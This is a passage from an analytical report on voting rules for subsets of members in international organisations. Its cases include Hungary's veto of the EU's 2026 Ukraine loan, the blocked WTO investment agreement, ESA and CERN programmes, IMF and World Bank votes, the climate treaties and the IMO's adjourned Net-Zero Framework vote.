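|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation creating the loan | Article 212, through enhanced cooperation | Qualified majority of the 24 participants | Majority of votes cast | 24 February 2026 |
| Amendment to the Ukraine Facility, an existing aid programme | Article 212 | Qualified majority of all 27 | Majority of votes cast | 24 February 2026 |
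| Amendment to the 2021–2027 budget framework | Article 312 | Unanimity of all 27 | Consent by a majority of all MEPs | 23 April 2026 |

Article 212 covers economic and financial cooperation with countries outside the EU. The third law let the EU budget guarantee the loan and pay the interest, which the budget commissioner estimated at about €1 billion in 2027 and €3 billion a year from 2028. The three non-participating members get their share of those costs back through an adjustment to their contributions.

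The Parliament approved all three laws on 11 February. By then Russian oil had stopped reaching Hungary and Slovakia through the Druzhba pipeline, which crosses Ukraine. Ukraine blamed a Russian attack, while Hungary and Slovakia said the pipeline was undamaged. *Hungary says it will block the EU’s $106 billion loan to Ukraine* (Spike, 2026) reported that Hungary would hold up the loan until the oil flowed again. The member states' ambassadors approved the first two laws on 20 February but did not vote on the third, according to Agence Europe's *Postponement* (2026). The Council adopted the first two on 24 February, but the Commission could not borrow the money without the third.

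Hungary used the same veto twice. In December, the veto helped it win an exemption from the costs, which was a fair request from a non-participant. In February, Hungary used the veto to ask for oil, which had nothing to do with the terms of the loan. The other governments had treated the December agreement as settled, but it was only a promise among leaders, and the treaty still required a vote.

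Hungary could have raised a better objection than the one its government gave. The headroom also backs other EU debts, for which Hungary shares responsibility, and guaranteeing another €90 billion leaves less headroom for those debts.

Article 327 of the TFEU bars non-participants from impeding an enhanced cooperation, and the 24 participants might have argued that Hungary was doing so. The argument would probably have failed, because Article 312 gives every member a vote on the long-term budget and makes no exception for this situation. Even if the case had been good, the Court would have taken longer to rule than Ukraine could wait. Ukraine expected to run short of money in April, and an International Monetary Fund programme worth about €8 billion depended on the loan.

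The deadlock ended in April, after Prime Minister Viktor Orbán lost Hungary's election and Ukraine finished repairing the pipeline. The Brussels Times' *EU backs €90 billion loan for Ukraine as Hungary lifts veto* (2026) linked Hungary's change of position to the return of the oil, Hungary's main condition. The ambassadors approved the budget change without debate on 22 April, and the Council adopted it in writing the next day.

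On the same day, the Council released the first €45 billion with the support of all 24 participants, according to EEAS's *Council finalises €90 billion support loan to Ukraine*. Hungary had no vote on that decision, although it had just spent two months blocking the guarantee for the loan.

The 24 participating states could have avoided the veto by guaranteeing the loan from their national budgets. They used the common budget, even though this exposed the loan to a veto, because 24 separate guarantees would have taken longer, many of them would have needed a national parliament's approval, and the loan would probably have cost more.

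### Did Slovakia block the loan too?

The February version of the briefing by Peters and colleagues lists both Hungary and Slovakia as blocking the budget change, but the March version lists only Hungary. The later version looks right. Agence Europe mentioned only a Hungarian reservation on 20 February. On 8 March, Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, announced that he was ready to block the loan if Hungary's position shifted after its election, according to The European Conservative's *Slovakia Ready To “Take Over Baton” from Hungary*. His announcement suggests that Slovakia was not already using its veto.

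The confusion may come from a package of sanctions against Russia that was due at the same time. Michigan Public's *EU approves a $106 billion loan package to help Ukraine* (2026) reported that both governments had opposed the sanctions in February.

Fico sided with Orbán at a summit in March, and Daily News Hungary's *Ukraine loan blocked at EU summit* described the two as blocking the payment jointly. The other 25 states called for the first instalment to be paid by early April. They included Czechia, which had stayed out of the loan but did not try to stop it. The Ukrainian news site Babel later quoted Slovakia's foreign minister as saying that his country would not oppose the loan, only the sanctions. Because one objection is enough under unanimity, Slovakia could support Hungary's veto without using its own, and it never had to show whether it would have kept blocking the payment alone.

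### Going to court

An outsider that loses the vote on authorisation can challenge the decision at the Court of Justice within two months. Spain and Italy tried this after the Council authorised 25 states in March 2011 to create the unitary patent. The Commission wanted the patent to rely on English, French and German, the working languages of the European Patent Office. The treaty requires unanimity on the languages of an EU patent, so Spain and Italy had been able to stop the plan for the whole Union. In joined cases C-274/11 and C-295/11, they argued that the others had used enhanced cooperation to get around their veto.

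The Court dismissed both cases in April 2013. It found nothing in the treaties to stop states from using enhanced cooperation where the whole Council would need unanimity. It left most of the judgement about whether this was a last resort to the Council, which was in the best position to know if governments might still compromise. The judges would check only that the Council had examined the matter carefully and impartially and had given adequate reasons. The Council had little difficulty showing this because the states had been negotiating over an EU patent for more than a decade.

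The Court also said that participants must not prevent outsiders from exercising their own powers and rights, but may adopt rules that the outsiders would have rejected as participants. If participants could not adopt such rules, the procedure would be nearly useless, since states usually stay out because they dislike the rules. Spain challenged the patent regulations themselves and lost again in 2015.

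In January 2013 the Council authorised eleven states to introduce a common tax on financial transactions, and Britain challenged the authorisation in court before the tax existed. Under the Commission's draft, a London bank could owe the tax because it traded with a German bank, or because it bought a German company's shares from another London bank. Britain argued that the tax would reach well beyond the eleven states. It also objected that other states' tax authorities would have to help collect the tax at their own expense, contrary to Article 332.

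In case C-209/13, decided in April 2014, the Court held that Britain's arguments were premature. The Council had only given the eleven participating states permission to proceed and had not yet settled who would pay the tax. Britain could raise its objections if the participants adopted the tax. It had sued partly as a precaution, in case the Court later ruled that the two-month deadline for suing had passed. The participants never agreed on the tax, so the Court never ruled on its effects abroad.

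The case shows that a vote or a lawsuit at the start is hard to use against spillovers, because the rules that might harm outsiders are often unwritten when the Council authorises a cooperation. By the time the participants adopt those rules, the bargaining is over. The right to attend and speak while the rules are being negotiated may do more to protect outsiders. In September 2013 the Council's lawyers advised that part of the draft tax exceeded the participants' powers and infringed the rights of other states, and ministers received that advice while they could still change the text.

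### One objection at the World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization (WTO), which has 166 members, makes it much harder for a subset of them to add their own rules to the institution's law. An agreement among only some members, called a plurilateral agreement, becomes part of WTO law only if the whole membership adds it to Annex 4 of the WTO's founding treaty by consensus. Any member can therefore block it by formally objecting, even if that member doesn't plan to take part (Jose, *The World Trade Organization Investment Facilitation Agreement*). The annex contains agreements on government procurement and civil aircraft, but members have added no new agreement since the WTO opened in 1995.

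The largest agreement now waiting is on investment facilitation. Seventy members began work on it in December 2017, and the participants completed the text in November 2023. It commits governments to publish their investment rules and simplify their permit procedures, and it offers poorer countries help to do this. It does not open markets to foreign investors or let them sue governments. Supporters say the reforms would benefit investors from every WTO member, including members that do not sign.

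By October 2026 the agreement had 131 participants, or 79% of the WTO's members. They had proposed adding it to Annex 4 twelve times and failed every time, according to Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026). India, Türkiye and South Africa were the main opponents at first. South Africa dropped its objection in December 2025, and Türkiye had dropped its own by the March 2026 ministerial meeting in Yaoundé, Cameroon. Kanth (2026) reported in *Trade* that India then appeared to have blocked the agreement single-handedly. Outlook India's *India Opposes China-Led IFD Pact's Entry into WTO Framework* quotes India's commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, as saying that the country "showed the courage to stand alone".

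India's legal objection is that the WTO's whole membership never authorised negotiations on investment and decided years ago not to pursue them. Its political concern is that a series of agreements among willing members would draw attention away from subjects such as agriculture, on which poorer countries have long waited for a deal. Supporters reply that WTO members have negotiated plurilateral agreements without a common mandate before, and that talks among all members have been stuck for years.

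Karl Sauvant and Rajesh Aggarwal point out in *Impasse at the WTO on investment facilitation* (SMN News) that 94 of the participants are developing countries and that India has already made many of the same reforms at home. These facts weaken India's claim to be protecting poorer members from the agreement, but not its argument about precedent.

*From “Chinese Practice” to “Global Rules”* (Gao, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that 129 participants declared in Yaoundé that they would start implementing the agreement while still seeking to bring it into the WTO. They can publish investment rules and speed up permits without India's consent. But unless the agreement is added to Annex 4, they cannot count on the WTO's committees, staff and dispute settlement.

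India softened its tone in September, when it circulated principles for safeguards on plurilateral agreements. Trade β Blog's *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (2026) found experts divided on whether this was a real change. India's paper left the safeguards for later and was part of wider talks on WTO reform, which aim for some outcome at the next ministerial conference in 2028. If India wants the whole reform package first, the investment agreement will probably stay outside the WTO until at least then. In early December, *India's WTO Paradox* (Mehta, 2026) still described India as resisting the agreement.

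A second blocked agreement has led to a dispute over the use of the WTO's name and staff. The 67 participants in an agreement on electronic commerce decided to apply it under interim arrangements. The WTO's director-general would serve as depositary, the official who receives each country's ratification, and the participants expected support from the WTO secretariat. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reported that Pakistan had no problem with the agreement's content but objected to the use of common institutions without the members' consent. The United States insisted that this was not a WTO agreement. Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) reported that in October the United States argued that the director-general had no authority to act as depositary, while the EU defended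 her right to do so.

### Does the outsiders' veto defeat the purpose?

Pakistan's complaint is reasonable. The staff work for all 166 members, and a subset that uses the organisation's name relies on a reputation that belongs to the others too. Small delegations have another reason to want new agreements to require approval, because each one brings meetings they may not be able to attend. This may explain why the group of African, Caribbean and Pacific states insisted in October that plurilateral deals must stay within the WTO's mandate and must not become a substitute for consensus. Forty of the group's 64 members participate in the investment agreement. Trade β Blog calls this inconsistent, but a government can like one agreement and still worry about being left out of later ones.

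These are good reasons to give all members a vote, but they do not show that each member needs a veto. The EU lets a qualified majority decide whether a group may use its institutions for enhanced cooperation, so Spain and Italy could not block the patent. With the support of 79% of the members, the investment agreement would easily pass the EU's 55% test for the number of states. However, the WTO's members have less in common than the EU's, and it has no commission or directly elected parliament to restrain a large majority. Some members may accept the WTO's rules only because nobody can add to them without their consent.

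The case for a veto is strongest when money is shared, because a majority that doesn't pay could otherwise spend what the others contribute. The case is much weaker once non-participants are guaranteed against loss, as they were by the collateral for the 2015 loan to Greece. Hungary had both an exemption and a veto, and it used the veto to obtain something else.

The main danger of unanimity is that a government may be tempted to trade its veto for something unrelated. For a small state, a veto over a €90 billion loan is worth far more than its interest in the budget's headroom. Lithuania's foreign minister, Kęstutis Budrys, told Euronews in February that the EU "cannot be disrupted each time by these vetoes" and called for new voting rules. The treaty allows the leaders to move decisions on the long-term budget to a qualified majority, but only if they first agree unanimously.

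A smaller change would be to add to the budget framework a standing permission to guarantee loans that only some members back, provided that the others are fully compensated. All 27 would still have to approve it, but only once, before anyone knew which state would stay out or what it might want in return.

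## How do other international organisations count votes within a subset?

The founding treaty of the European Space Agency (ESA) lets some members run a programme together, pay for it themselves and adopt its budget without the others' votes. The EU had no standing permission of this kind when 24 of its members wanted to lend to Ukraine. Lenders, climate treaties and a human rights organisation use other methods to leave non-participants out of the count.

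### One council, many programmes

ESA had 23 member states in November 2025. All of them must pay towards its science missions and basic activities, but they can choose whether to join most other programmes, including launchers and navigation.

Under ESA's *Convention for the establishment of a European Space Agency* (2005), the Council must first accept an optional programme by a majority of all members, or 12 of 23, with one vote each. Every member state then takes part unless it formally declares within three months that it does not want to, whereas EU states have to ask for enhanced cooperation. The participants then draw up a declaration setting out the programme's phases, its expected cost and each state's share. A state that cannot accept these terms by the deadline drops out.

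After that, outsiders have no vote on matters that concern "exclusively" that programme, and the Council does not count them when it calculates a majority. ESA's *Convention Rules* govern the meetings. The chair checks that a majority of the participants is present. Delegates from any member state may ask to speak, but normally only the participants' delegates vote. The participants can let an outsider vote if they all agree.

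The rule can exclude very large members. According to ESA's *Subscription to optional programmes at the CM25* (2025), 17 states pay for PRODEX, a programme for scientific experiments in space. Germany, Britain, France and Italy, the agency's four most populous members, do not, so they have no vote on PRODEX's annual budget. Under the convention's standard rule, that budget needs votes from two-thirds of the participants, or 12 of 17. Belgium and Switzerland together supply 74% of the money but have only two of the 17 votes.

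Some of the convention's other rules protect large contributors. An annual budget must stay within the total cost the participants agreed in advance. Two-thirds of the participants can end a programme if they also supply two-thirds of the contributions. Belgium pays 41% of PRODEX and could block termination alone, while Switzerland, with 32%, is just short of the share needed. If a programme's costs overrun by more than 20%, any participant may leave.

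A country outside ESA can have a vote that a member lacks, because the convention allows the agency to give non-members a vote on programmes they help to pay for. Canada, which is not a member, committed €4 million in Bremen to a new Earth observation programme called European Resilience from Space. It could therefore vote on the programme's business, while Sweden, a founding member that contributed nothing to it, could only listen and comment.

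This arrangement depends on ESA's ability to separate each programme's finances. ESA has one general budget and a separate budget for each programme. All members pay the fixed common costs, and participants pay their programme's direct costs and its share of the other overheads. The benefits are also fairly separate, because companies from participating states get preference for a programme's contracts. A non-participating member has no vote on the programme, but it also does not pay for it and would have had little claim to the contracts.

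The separation is not complete, because all members vote on the Director General, who runs every programme and whose appointment requires a two-thirds majority of them. All members must also agree unanimously, normally every three years, on the resources for the science missions and other basic activities. A government with a grievance about an optional programme could hold up that decision, much as Hungary held up the EU budget change.

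At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, a member generally has no vote on a programme it has not joined, unless the matter directly affects another programme in which it does take part. This rule is in the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), amended in 1971. For example, if a plan for a new accelerator would force an older one to close for a year, members that take part only in the older accelerator's programme could vote on the plan, but members that take part in neither programme could not.

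At ESA, a matter that concerns two programmes does not concern either one exclusively, so every member may vote on it, including states that take part in neither. CERN's rule is better here because it gives a vote only to members with something at stake, but it requires someone to judge what counts as a direct effect.

For its largest decisions, such as changing the definition of a programme, CERN requires the approval of two-thirds of all members, including two-thirds of the programme's participants. If CERN had 24 members and nine of them took part in a programme, a change would need 16 votes, at least six of them from participants. Even if all nine participants agreed, they would need votes from seven non-participants, and any four participants could block the change. The European Banking Authority's double majority differs in requiring a majority among non-participants.

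A single participant sometimes has a veto. CERN's Council can set a minimum period for which states must stay in a programme and a limit on spending during that period. It can later change either one only if no participating state votes against the change. Without this rule, non-participating states could help raise the spending limit for a programme they do not pay for.

The original treaty linked voting to payment even more explicitly. Under the text in the treaty collection of the FCDO (1960), Britain's foreign ministry, a member could vote on a supplementary programme only if it had agreed to contribute to it or had helped to pay for the facilities concerned. Both organisations also suspend the votes of members that fall too far behind with their payments. The suspension can apply to a single programme, so a state that stops paying for a telescope programme need not lose its vote on a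 rocket programme.

CERN member states keep good access to the Council even when they do not take part in a programme. The Council's rules of procedure allow delegates of all member states to attend even its closed meetings (CERN, 2023). But each state must take part in at least one programme that the treaty classes as basic, just as all ESA members must support the science missions. This requirement gives both organisations a reliable income for the institution that all members share.

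### One board, several counts

A council with one vote per state can leave non-participants' votes out of the count. This is harder on the executive boards of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, because most directors each represent several countries, which may include both participants and non-participants.

The IMF creates a reserve asset called special drawing rights (SDRs) and distributes it to countries, which can exchange it for dollars, euros and a few other currencies. The *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund* divide the organisation into a General Department, which does the lending, and an SDR Department, which is optional for members to join.

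Under Article XXI, a director may vote on a matter that belongs exclusively to the SDR Department if at least one of the countries the director represents is a participant, and may cast only the participants' votes. Suppose five countries with 60,000 votes between them share a director, and one of them, with 15,000 votes, is not a participant. The director casts 60,000 votes on a loan to Argentina but 45,000 on a matter that concerns only SDRs. The quorum and the required majority are also based only on participants' votes.

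All members vote on whether a matter is exclusive to the SDR Department. A decision on how to value the SDR affects both departments, so it needs the required majority in each.

The rule has no practical effect today because every IMF member has joined the SDR Department. In the early 1970s several had not, including Saudi Arabia and Kuwait. The rule would apply again if a participant left, which the treaty allows at any time.

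The IMF does not need a second board or staff to run the SDR Department, only a record of which costs and assets belong to it. A 1969 amendment created the department, which the IMF describes as having its own balance sheet. The IMF charges participants for the department's upkeep in proportion to the SDRs it has allocated to them. For the financial year ending in April 2014, the bill was only SDR 1.4 million.

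The World Bank Group puts the subset in a separate legal body. The International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD) lends mainly to middle-income countries, while the International Development Association (IDA) gives grants and cheap loans to the poorest. The International Finance Corporation invests in private companies, and the Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency insures investors. According to the World Bank's *Boards of Directors*, each of the four has its own board, but largely the same people sit on them.

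Christopher MacLennan, a Canadian, is one of the World Bank's 25 executive directors. The Bank's page for his office, *EDS07*, lists the 13 countries he represents: Canada, Ireland and eleven states in and around the Caribbean. All 13 belong to the IBRD, but Jamaica and Antigua and Barbuda are not members of IDA. The following totals come from adding up his countries' votes in the Bank's *Subscriptions and Voting Power of Member Countries* (April 2026) and *Voting Power of Member Countries* (end of 2025).

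| | IBRD | IDA |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 71,312 | 910,002 |
| Ireland | 10,272 | 130,882 |
| Jamaica | 4,598 | – |
| Antigua and Barbuda | 1,581 | – |
| The other nine countries | 15,466 | 441,562 |
| **MacLennan's votes** | **103,229** | **1,482,446** |
| All votes | 2,918,202 | 33,117,431 |
| MacLennan's share | 3.54% | 4.48% |

MacLennan could therefore support an IBRD loan to Brazil with 3.54% of the votes and, a few minutes later, an IDA grant to Haiti with 4.48%. His share is larger in IDA although he represents fewer members there. The World Bank's *IBRD Articles of Agreement* require him to cast all his votes the same way, and the same applies in IDA. If Ireland opposes the loan to Brazil and he supports it, Ireland's 10,272 votes count in favour. The directors seldom vote formally, but they can all work out what the result would be.

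The shares differ because each body allots votes in its own way. The World Bank's *Allocation of Votes by Organization* explains that an IBRD member gets one vote per share, plus the same number of basic votes as every other member. IDA allots votes under the rules of each replenishment, the periodic round in which governments refill its funds. Britain has been a generous donor and has 6.95% of the votes in IDA, while China has 2.51%. In the IBRD, Britain has 3.75% and China 5.75%.

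A country can even have a veto in one body but not in the other. The Congressional Research Service's *The World Bank* notes that amending the IBRD's founding treaty takes 85% of the votes. The United States has 15.98%, so it can block an amendment alone, but its 9.56% in IDA is not enough for a veto there.

Jamaica has no votes in IDA, but MacLennan, the director it helped to elect, sits on IDA's board and can raise its concerns. Jamaica still has less of a voice there than Sweden has through its own minister in ECOFIN, because MacLennan also represents twelve other countries, and Canada alone supplies most of his votes.

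The arrangement depends on legal separation. The World Bank's *IDA Articles of Agreement* require IDA to keep its funds apart from the IBRD's, and neither body is liable for the other's debts. IDA can still use the IBRD's staff and offices and reimburse it for the cost. Legal separation protects non-participants more firmly than a separate budget would. If a large IDA borrower defaulted, a non-participant such as Jamaica would owe nothing. But a new legal body needs its own treaty, which governments have to negotiate and ratify. That effort makes sense for a fund that will lend for decades, but probably not for a five-year research programme.

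### One conference, three treaties

Three climate treaties share a conference but have different members. In 2026 the UN's 1992 framework convention had 198 parties, counting the EU as one. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol had 192 and the 2015 Paris Agreement had 194. Canada, for example, belongs to the convention and the Paris Agreement but left the Kyoto Protocol in 2012.

Under Article 13 of the Kyoto Protocol and Article 16 of the Paris Agreement, the annual conference of the UN climate convention also serves as the meeting of the parties to each of these later treaties. The meetings share a president, but each treaty has a separate agenda. When the conference deals with the Paris Agreement, convention parties that haven't joined the agreement may observe, but only parties to the agreement take decisions. The International Maritime Organization follows a similar rule when a committee of all its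 members amends a treaty that only some have joined.

The climate treaties also restrict who can run meetings on Paris Agreement business. The conference has a bureau of officers from different regions. If one of them represents a country outside the agreement, the agreement's parties elect a replacement from among themselves for that business. The EU Council has no equivalent rule, and a minister from the country holding the presidency can chair business on which that country has no vote.

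The United States now has a different status under the convention than under the two later treaties. It signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it. It left the Paris Agreement for the second time on 27 January 2026, one year after giving notice. President Trump also ordered a withdrawal from the framework convention that month, but withdrawal takes effect at least a year after the UN receives notice, so the country remained a party throughout 2026. At the November 2026 conference, it had a party's rights on convention business and an observer's rights on Kyoto and Paris business.

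That had not happened before with the Paris Agreement. The parties held no session during the first American withdrawal, which lasted from November 2020 to February 2021.

The change in status deprives the United States of a vote, but losing the power to object matters more. The parties have never agreed on a general voting rule, so they decide by consensus, and a determined objection from one large country can stop a text. In Dubai in 2023, the parties to the Paris Agreement called for a transition away from fossil fuels in energy systems. If they wanted to strengthen that call now, an American delegate could ask for the floor and speak against it, but the conference president could still declare the text adopted.

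This method needs little more than an accurate list of parties and a clear agenda for each treaty, but it works less well for budgets. One secretariat in Bonn serves all three treaties, and the convention's parties adopt its core budget by consensus. As long as the United States belongs to the convention, it can object to a budget that pays for work on an agreement it has left. Its share of that budget was also more than a fifth, and when it stopped paying in 2025, Michael Bloomberg's foundation offered to help cover the shortfall. ESA would not have this problem with an optional programme, because a state that stayed out would never have been part of the programme's budget.

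### A committee with fewer members

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation in Strasbourg with 46 member states. It is separate from the EU, whose own councils have similar names. Its governing body is the Committee of Ministers, where ambassadors usually stand in for the foreign ministers. Some members run joint activities under "partial agreements", such as Eurimages, a fund that has supported film co-productions since the late 1980s.

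Under the present rules, which date from a 1993 resolution, the whole committee must first authorise a partial agreement by two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all members. If all 46 members vote, at least 31 must be in favour, so 16 can block the agreement, whereas at the World Trade Organization a single member can. The states that want to take part then adopt the agreement's statute among themselves.

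For later decisions, such as the annual budget, the Committee of Ministers meets in a "restricted composition" of only the participants' representatives, so no votes have to be disregarded. Non-participating members lose their seat in the formal decision as well as their vote. This hardly matters for a film fund, but it would if the participants were writing rules that affected other countries.

Countries outside the Council of Europe can join some of its agreements, and their representatives then sit with the participants' ambassadors. The anti-corruption body GRECO works this way and includes Kazakhstan. A subset can also grow to include every member of the common institution. GRECO began in 1999 with 17 states, and all Council of Europe members have since joined.

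Each partial agreement has its own budget, and the Council of Europe's secretariat supplies the staff. An agreement needs a large majority to see no harm in the activity and enough states willing to pay for it. If a big contributor leaves, the remaining participants have to pay more or do less, because they cannot charge the members that stayed out.

### Who attends, votes, pays and supplies the staff

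All six arrangements draw their staff from the common institution, so non-participants often have some influence over the people who do a subset's work, even where the money is separate.

| Subset | Who attends | Who votes | Who pays | Who staffs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESA optional programme | All members | Participants, with one vote each | Participants, while all members share fixed common costs | ESA, under a Director General appointed by all members |
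| CERN programme | All members | Participants and members of other programmes directly affected; all members on the largest decisions | Participants | CERN |
| IMF's SDR Department | The IMF's executive directors | Directors, using only participants' votes | Participants | IMF |
| World Bank's IDA | Directors who represent at least one IDA member | The same directors, using only IDA members' votes | Mainly donor governments and borrowers' repayments | World Bank, with IDA reimbursing its share |
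| Kyoto Protocol and Paris Agreement | All parties to the framework convention, some as observers | Parties to the treaty in question, by consensus | Convention parties, with a separate scale of contributions for Kyoto | UN climate secretariat |
| Council of Europe partial agreement | Participants | Participants | Participants | Council of Europe |

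## Who decides whether a matter belongs to the subset?

At the European Space Agency, members have no vote on matters that concern "exclusively" a programme they have not joined. Somebody has to decide which matters those are, and this decision, called classification, determines who may vote. Control over classification would let participants exclude members whose opposition they fear, or let non-participants vote on commitments that do not bind them.

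The House of Commons let its Speaker, who had no stake in the result, decide which laws counted as English. Most international organisations have no comparable official and rely on a rule, a court or the members themselves to decide.

### Leaving doubtful cases to everyone

When IMF members disagree about whether a matter belongs exclusively to the department for special drawing rights (SDRs), the question counts as general business under Article XXI of the Articles of Agreement, so all members vote on it, not just the department's participants. All members also vote on questions of general administration, including how much the participants reimburse the IMF for running the department. A decision on SDR business must also be labelled as one, which gives directors a chance to challenge the label.

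This default protects outsiders, but it could be dangerous for a small subset. If the participants held 40% of all votes, the other members could declare every matter common business and then vote on it. The IMF avoided that risk because members with three-quarters of the quotas, which largely determine voting power, had to join before the department could start. The participants were therefore sure to win any dispute over classification if they voted together.

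The members also settled the rule before anyone had a stake in a particular dispute. Gold (1969), who was the IMF's general counsel, explains in *Legal Technique in the Creation of a New International Reserve Asset* that the amendment creating SDRs needed the acceptance of 67 of the IMF's 111 members. States that planned to stay out of the department could therefore help decide how to classify its business.

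The IMF's executive board interprets the Articles, and a member can appeal its decisions to the board of governors, which has a committee for this purpose. No outside court reviews the result. If a question concerns only the SDR Department, the governors decide whether a non-participant's governor may vote on it in that committee. Every IMF member now participates in the department, so nobody has a reason to test these provisions.

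### Two British lawsuits

In the EU, classification usually depends on a measure's legal basis, the treaty article under which the Council adopts it. The Commission chooses the legal basis when it drafts a proposal, and its choice can give non-participating states a vote or deny them one. The 2014 regulation on winding up failing banks applies only to states under ECB supervision, but its legal basis is the single market article, so Britain and all the other non-participating states had a vote on it.

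A member state that thinks the Council has wrongly excluded it can go to the Court of Justice. Britain did so over measures linked to the Schengen area of passport-free travel. It had kept its own border controls but took part in much of Schengen's police cooperation, and a protocol gave it two ways to take part in more of Schengen. Article 4 let it ask to join existing Schengen rules, if every participating state agreed. Article 5 let it notify the Council that it wished to take part in a new measure that built on those rules.

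Britain used Article 5 when the Commission proposed Frontex, the EU's border agency. The UK Parliament's *Select Committee on European Union Ninth Report* recounts that the government gave notice within three months of the proposal, was refused and sued. In case C-77/05, it argued that Article 5 stood on its own, so notice was enough even though Britain did not apply the Schengen border rules. As a fallback, it argued that only measures inseparable from the existing rules should count as building on them, and that Britain should be free to join anything more loosely related under its general right to opt in to EU immigration law.

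Britain lost on both points in December 2007. The European Court of Justice's press release *Judgments of the Court of Justice* (2007) states that Britain could help adopt a new Schengen measure only to the extent that it already took part in the provisions on which the measure was based. Without this limit, Britain could have used Article 5 to avoid the consent that Article 4 required.

To decide whether a measure builds on Schengen, the Court borrowed the test it uses for disputes over legal basis. The classification must depend on objective factors that judges can review, in particular the measure's aim and content. Frontex was meant to improve control of the external borders, on which the Schengen states rely because they have given up checks between themselves. It therefore built on Schengen, regardless of how Britain or the Council preferred to classify it.

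Britain also lost a case about security features in passports that day. It had asked the European Court of Justice to annul the passport regulation but, until the Council replaced it, keep all of it in force except the part that excluded Britain. In *Schengen, the European Court of Justice and Flexibility Under the Lisbon Treaty*, Fletcher reads the two judgments as a clear rebuke to Britain's habit of picking and choosing.

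Police access to the Visa Information System, a shared database of visa applications, was harder to classify. In 2008 the Council decided to let national police forces and Europol, the EU's police agency, consult the data to fight terrorism and other serious crime, according to the text on EUR-Lex. Britain took part in police cooperation but not in the common visa policy. The Council adopted the decision under the treaty's articles on police cooperation, but it also treated the decision as a development of Schengen's visa rules and therefore excluded Britain. Statewatch's *British government sues EU Council over decision to exclude UK* reports the government's objection that the decision was wrongly classified as a Schengen measure. The classification mattered because such decisions required unanimity, so Britain would have had a veto if it had been allowed to take part.

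The Court dismissed the case, C-482/08, in October 2010. According to Zhang's *Eating the Cake Too* (2017), it found that the contested decision developed the Schengen rules and was not merely a police measure. The Court accepted that the decision had a policing purpose, but police could use the database only because the Schengen states ran a common visa system, and the conditions for access depended on that system.

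That answer is defensible, since a state has a weak claim to set the terms for consulting a database it does not help to run. But the test is less objective than it sounds, because the decision's aim was police work and its content was a visa database, and the Court had to choose which mattered more.

Judicial review was also slow. More than three years passed between the adoption of the Frontex regulation and the judgment, and more than two in the visa database case. Frontex had been working since 2005, so a British victory would have come too late to influence how the agency was set up.

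### A vote to postpone a vote

A matter that clearly belongs to a subset can still depend on outsiders' votes, because outsiders may have a say in when the subset decides it. This happened in October 2025 at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping.

The IMO has 176 member states. MARPOL, its main treaty on pollution from ships, has an annex on air pollution that only some members have joined. Global Maritime Forum's *A guide to the IMO's Net-Zero Framework* counts 111 parties to this Annex VI, with about 97% of the world's fleet by tonnage. The IMO's environment committee, which is open to all members, met in an extraordinary session to add new rules to the annex. The rules, called the Net-Zero Framework, would have set a standard for the greenhouse gas emissions of marine fuels and charged ships that missed it.

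IMO's *Annotations to the provisional agenda and provisional timetable* (2025) placed the adoption under Article 16(2) of MARPOL. That article requires a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting, which for Annex VI means parties to the annex. The whole committee may discuss an amendment, but only the parties may adopt it ("for adoption by the Parties", in IMO's *Report of the Marine Environment Protection Committee on its seventy-fifth session*).

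The parties did not get to vote on adopting the Net-Zero Framework. Seas At Risk's *A year's delay for shipping's decarbonisation* describes how Brazil asked for that vote and Saudi Arabia then moved to adjourn for twelve months. The IMO's legal department advised that a procedural motion comes before a substantive one. Lloyd's List's *IMO to delay Net-Zero Framework vote for one year* reports that 57 states voted to adjourn and 49 voted against, with 21 abstaining and eight absent. The Pacific island states walked out in protest.

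States outside Annex VI could vote on this adjournment motion. The IMO's founding convention gives every member one vote in the committee and requires a simple majority of those voting, unless another treaty provides otherwise. MARPOL sets a different rule for adopting amendments, but not for adjournment. The count confirms that the committee followed the general rule, since at least 16 of the 127 states that voted or abstained cannot have been parties to the annex.

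Whether these states changed the outcome is uncertain, because the totals do not separate them from the parties. They changed it only if they supported the adjournment by a margin of eight or more. For example, if there were exactly 16 of them and they split 13 to 3 in favour, the parties alone would have rejected the adjournment by 46 to 44. An official record might settle the question, but *IMO MEPC/ES.2 Meeting Summary* (2025), by LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's ship registry, reports that the IMO will not release one until the session reconvenes and concludes.

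It is also unclear whether the framework would have passed. The committee approved the draft in April 2025 by 63 votes to 16, but some of the states that supported it then voted for the adjournment in October, as Argus' *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025) reported. Herbert's *MEPC ES2 Meeting Brief* put the opposition close to the third it needed to block adoption, but Seas At Risk points out that a vote to adjourn was not necessarily a vote against the framework. The motion let opponents stop the framework without showing that they had a third of the parties behind them.

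The parties also still had to vote on how the rules would take effect. LISCR lists two options. The first would require two-thirds of the parties, with half the world's tonnage, to notify their acceptance. The second would treat silence as acceptance unless a third of the parties, or parties with half the tonnage, objected. BIMCO (2025), a shipowners' association, thought the committee was close to voting on this when Saudi Arabia made its motion.

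The adjournment also delayed three less contentious amendments to Annex VI that the committee had bundled with the framework. BIMCO called them hostages and expected a member state to bring them back separately. The committee adopted an amendment on data reporting in spring 2026, according to IMO's *Report of the Marine Environment Protection Committee on its eighty-fourth session*.

### What happened after the year was up

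IMO (2025) announced that the extraordinary session would resume in twelve months. The organisers reserved 4 December 2026 for it, provided the regular committee confirmed that it wanted the session to reconvene. On 30 November, the IMO extended the regular committee's meeting to cover that day (Ship & Bunker, *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85*, 2026). The extraordinary session stayed adjourned, and the parties again had no vote.

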